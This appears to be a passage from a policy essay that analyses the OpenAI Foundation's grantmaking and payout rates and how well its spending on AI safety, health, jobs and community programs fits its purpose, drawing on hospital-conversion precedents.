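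The foundations also varied in their independence from the companies. The three joint-venture foundations shared directors with the for-profit hospitals, but their officials told GAO that the foundations had made no grants to support those hospitals. The Tennessee foundation had planned to provide such support by buying a nuclear laboratory.

The Good Samaritan Charitable Trust in California is the most useful precedent for an AI lab. It ran nine school health centers that gave free care to low-income children, which is about as close to a hospital's purpose as a foundation can get. The trust was also independent of Columbia/HCA, the company that had bought its hospitals, and its officials said they were responsible for checking that the company kept the promises in the purchase agreement.

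### Empire Blue Cross

A New York law passed in January 2002 let Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a nonprofit insurer, become a for-profit company. The law gave 95 percent of the insurer's charitable value to the state, largely to pay for raises for health care workers, and the other 5 percent to a new health foundation.

New York's legislature had directed where a charity's assets would go and made the state the main beneficiary. Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005) argued that it had no power to do this, relying on several centuries of common law that denied legislatures the right to redirect charitable funds. They also argued that the attorney general should have defended the public's interest in the assets instead of defending the state. They concluded that New York had undermined the nonprofit form and raised constitutional concerns. But New York's highest court rejected a challenge to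 the law in 2005.

In the state's defense, elected legislators made the decision, and raises for health workers are much closer to an insurer's purpose than an aerospace program is. But if the state would have paid for $1 billion in raises anyway, using charitable money only saves taxpayers $1 billion, and patients get nothing extra. A foundation required to spend its money on new work at least avoids that problem.

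The Empire case also shows a weakness in relying on an attorney general, who both protects charities and serves as the state's lawyer. If California's legislature tried to claim part of the OpenAI Foundation's stake to close a budget deficit, the attorney general would face the same conflict. Most of the people the Foundation is meant to benefit don't live in California and couldn't vote against the legislators who took the money. But New York's approach would be harder to repeat, because the Foundation already holds its shares and needs no new law to keep them.

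### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid for

When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, Taylor, the Foundation's chair, announced a $25 billion commitment to health and curing diseases and to "technical solutions to AI resilience", which he described as maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks. He set no deadline and did not divide the money between the two areas.

The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it through one program. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that 208 American community groups received $40.5 million that December, or about $195,000 each. The grants were unrestricted. Almost none of the 2025 money can have gone to AI safety research.

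The OpenAI Foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026. In March, Taylor promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. The table lists the largest programs it had announced by then. The last row combines two rounds of grants to community groups; the second went to 163 nonprofits, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

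| Program | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and economic futures | $250 million | 38% |
| AI resilience | $130 million | 20% |
| Public data for health | $125 million | 19% |
| AI for Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | 15% |
| Community groups | $59.5 million | 9% |
| Total | $664.5 million | |

Announcements and approvals don't match exactly, and the table leaves out smaller or shared programs, such as a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use AI in public services. Several hundred million dollars of the $1 billion therefore has no published breakdown that outsiders can add up.

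The share for safety is smaller than the resilience row suggests. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba divided that program into protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, and gave one total of more than $130 million for all four. If each received a quarter, about $33 million went to model safety, or 3 percent of the $1 billion. Even if model safety received everything, its share would be 13 percent. The Foundation may have made more resilience grants since Zaremba wrote in June, but a charity with this purpose should not find it hard to publish how much it gives to model safety.

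### Whether a minimum payout applies

In 2025, the Foundation gave away the equivalent of 0.02 percent of the $167 billion in assets on its tax return. That comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation received its shares only in late October. The $1 billion it approved in 2026 equals 0.6 percent of the same assets. At that pace, it would approve $1.5 billion, or 0.9 percent, over a full year.

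The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity despite its name, so it is exempt from the US tax rule that generally requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, written after the recapitalization, also finds that it still qualifies as a public charity. The California memorandum sets no spending minimum either. If the 5 percent rule did apply, the Foundation would have to spend roughly $8.4 billion a year, more than five times its pace in 2026.

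A charity whose assets are shares in a private company may need several years to reach 5 percent. To raise $8.4 billion in 2026, the Foundation would have had to sell shares worth about three-quarters of what OpenAI had secured from investors by early November. But nobody can make the Foundation reach 5 percent later. At $1.5 billion a year, it would take almost 17 years to pay out the $25 billion it pledged, even if every grant counted toward the pledge, and jobs and community grants seem not to. Not For Private Gain judged in September 2026 that the Foundation had made progress toward its philanthropic goals, "if perhaps slowly".

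### Safety research and oversight

Not For Private Gain proposes the most direct use of the money, which is for the nonprofit's charitable work to address AI safety. This use best fits the nonprofit's purpose. Safety research is also a public good that companies have reason to underfund, since a lab that finds a way to detect deceptive models pays the full cost while its competitors share the benefit.

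The field can probably use much more money well than it gets now. When OpenAI gave a grant for outside alignment research, it chose a British government research organization partly because that body already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Testing models also takes a lot of computing power, which money can buy quickly. The main objection is that the field may still be too small to use so much money well. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, 1 percent of the Foundation's stake would pay 4,000 of them, and there may not be that many people with the right training. A sudden increase in funding might mostly raise salaries.

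Oversight of OpenAI itself would cost less and may be worth more, and it would serve the Foundation's purpose as directly as any grant. Not For Private Gain warned in September that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access it needs to supervise the company. The memorandum lets the Foundation borrow the company's engineers, but those engineers would be checking their own employer. A hundred engineers who worked only for the Foundation, at $1 million each, would cost $100 million a year, which is 0.05 percent of its stake and about the same as it has committed to Alzheimer's disease.

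### Harms to the public

Other funders would rather help the people who have to live with AI's effects. Humanity AI (2026), a separate fund, opened a $10 million call for community-led projects in education, work and the arts. It invited workers, students and artists to shape how AI is built and governed, and to challenge AI that doesn't serve them. Its executive director, Beth Goldberg, said the aim was a better future "with AI or without it". The nonprofits and labor leaders behind the April 2025 petition seem to want something similar, since they asked for OpenAI's charitable assets to go to independent charities.

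Their best argument is that "all of humanity" cannot speak for itself, so a small group of AI experts will decide what benefits it unless someone pays other people to take part. A technically safe model could still leave many people poorer. Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs the Foundation's resilience program, agrees on this last point, telling Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, that even the safest models would not solve the problem of lost jobs.

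The Foundation's $250 million for jobs is less than $2 per American worker, which is enough for research and small experiments but not for much direct help. Governments already have unemployment insurance and retraining programs that they could expand. The community grants have also gone only to groups in the United States, which is odd for a charity meant to benefit everyone. Money for independent research and advocacy probably does more than money for services, because it may change what governments and companies spend.

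### Curing disease and other good causes

The Foundation's own leaders argue for funding medical research. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) note that AI has begun producing new results in parts of mathematics, where it can check an answer without collecting new data. They expect biology to be different because many of the remaining breakthroughs will need new observations. They want the Foundation to pay for data that everyone can use, because perhaps no single institution has enough reason to do so.

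Some of their grants are hard to fault. About 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because researchers can't predict how the body will absorb them. One grantee, OpenADMET, will create open data and run competitions to see whether AI models can predict this better. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire the regulatory files of abandoned drug programs and publish them so that others don't repeat their mistakes. Researchers at the University of North Carolina will measure how the immune system responds to hundreds of tumors, to help design personal cancer vaccines.

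Such grants would also satisfy the nonprofit's older purpose, because they produce data that anyone can use to develop AI. A cure for Alzheimer's would benefit people whether or not AGI arrives, whereas safety grants may achieve nothing if researchers are working on the wrong problem.

Many governments, companies and foundations already pay for medical research. Unlike the Foundation, none of them can appoint OpenAI's directors, and few have as much reason to pay for independent work on AI safety. The two health programs in the table received $225 million, compared with $130 million for all of AI resilience. Medical research deserves a place in the Foundation's budget, but I find it hard to justify putting it ahead of the work the Foundation is best placed to support.

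### Keeping the shares

Nobody seems to have argued publicly that the Foundation should spend little for now and keep its shares, though it has done nearly that. Taylor came nearest when he wrote that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more as the company succeeded, and that the nonprofit would use the stake to fund its philanthropy.

The financial argument for delaying grants is strong if the shares keep rising. They gained about 54 percent in the 11 months after the recapitalization, so a $1 billion grant at closing would have used up shares that were worth $1.54 billion by September. A charity that waits might also learn which problems matter most before it commits its money.

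Whether to wait depends on how fast the value of a grant falls. If the shares grow by 15 percent a year, the Foundation's money will double in five years, and waiting is worthwhile only if a dollar of grants in 2031 does at least half as much good as a dollar now. That is probably true of disease research, but it may not be true of safety research, because a method for controlling advanced AI is far more useful before the AI exists than afterwards. Taylor praised the deal for giving the nonprofit resources "before AGI arrives", which is an argument for spending some of them soon. Waiting also carries the risk that the shares could fall.

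The argument from influence is weaker, because the Foundation could sell most of its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors. It would need to keep only some of the shares to help protect those directors from dismissal.

A foundation can control a company and still give generously. Critics comparing OpenAI's structure with that of Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. OpenAI's foundation could adopt both practices without giving up control.

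### Grants cannot replace safe conduct

OpenAI's first charitable plan would have left the nonprofit with money but no control, as if grants could make up for whatever the company did. Twelve of the 14 hospitals in GAO's study negotiated promises from the buyer as well as money, such as continued charity care or an emergency room that would stay open. The sellers understood that a foundation's grants would not help a patient whom the hospital had turned away. Some of the promises were short, though. The buyer of Mary Black Memorial Hospital agreed to keep up charity care for five years and acute care for at least eight.

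The same is true of AI safety. An outside researcher with a Foundation grant can find a better way to test models, but only OpenAI can use it on a model it has not released, and only OpenAI or the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release. OpenAI also spent $34 billion in 2025, about 260 times the resilience grants Zaremba announced.

Zaremba defended the resilience program by telling Heath, "There is no way to align fire. There is no way to align electricity." The comparison is misleading because nobody designed fire, whereas OpenAI decides how to train its models and when to release them. He is more careful in his essay, where he calls alignment, or making AI do what people intend, critical and central to the Foundation's work. He also wants independent institutions to evaluate models, and he is right that society needs defenses against other companies' AI too.

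Outside evaluators need the company's cooperation, no matter how much funding they have. Altman said he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the program that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A grant would not give evaluators more access, but the Foundation's board could do so by directing the company to open its systems to them.

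Lobbying is another example. Not For Private Gain objects that the rule that puts the mission first in safety decisions doesn't explicitly extend to areas such as lobbying. The company could therefore spend money opposing a safety law while its nonprofit owner paid researchers to study the risks the law was meant to reduce. Even a very generous grants program wouldn't make that a sensible use of a charity's power.

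### Paying for criticism of OpenAI

A good evaluator may find problems that lower OpenAI's value. If a $10 million grant led to a report that cut the company's value by 1 percent, the Foundation's shares would lose about $1.9 billion at the $852 billion valuation. Its board would also have to accept public criticism of a company that most board members help to direct. Even if the Foundation never turned down a critic, researchers hoping for a second grant might soften their findings.

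Besides Zaremba, the Foundation's senior staff from OpenAI include Anna Makanju, a former vice president, and Jeff Arnold, an early member. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the disease program, came from an outside grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. He is therefore more independent of OpenAI, but he runs the program whose staff have the least reason to criticize the company.

Grants can also help the company directly. A grant that helps a city or a charity adopt AI could bring OpenAI a new customer. In 1997 the National Association of Attorneys General resolved that conversion proceeds should not benefit the for-profit buyer. The Foundation lets grantees of its community fund choose any AI product or none, which is a sensible precaution. It should apply the same rule to all its programs and publish how much grant money goes to OpenAI's services.

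Unrestricted grants that last several years would protect critics to some extent, because a grantee whose funding is secure until 2031 can publish an unwelcome report in 2027 with less fear of losing it. The Foundation could also let its two directors who don't sit on the company's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, make the final decisions on safety grants. Both changes would be easy, but the money would still come from a charity that loses money when OpenAI's share price falls.

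A separate trust would solve more of the problem. The Foundation could give shares worth $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of its stake, to trustees with no ties to OpenAI, and require them to sell the shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere. If the trust spent 5 percent a year, it could put $250 million annually into safety research and scrutiny of AI companies, nearly twice the resilience grants announced in June. The model conversion act of the 1990s called for this kind of complete independence. The Foundation can't be that independent while it controls the company, but it can fund a trust that is. Selling that many shares would be easier after a public offering, though the board could choose the trustees now.
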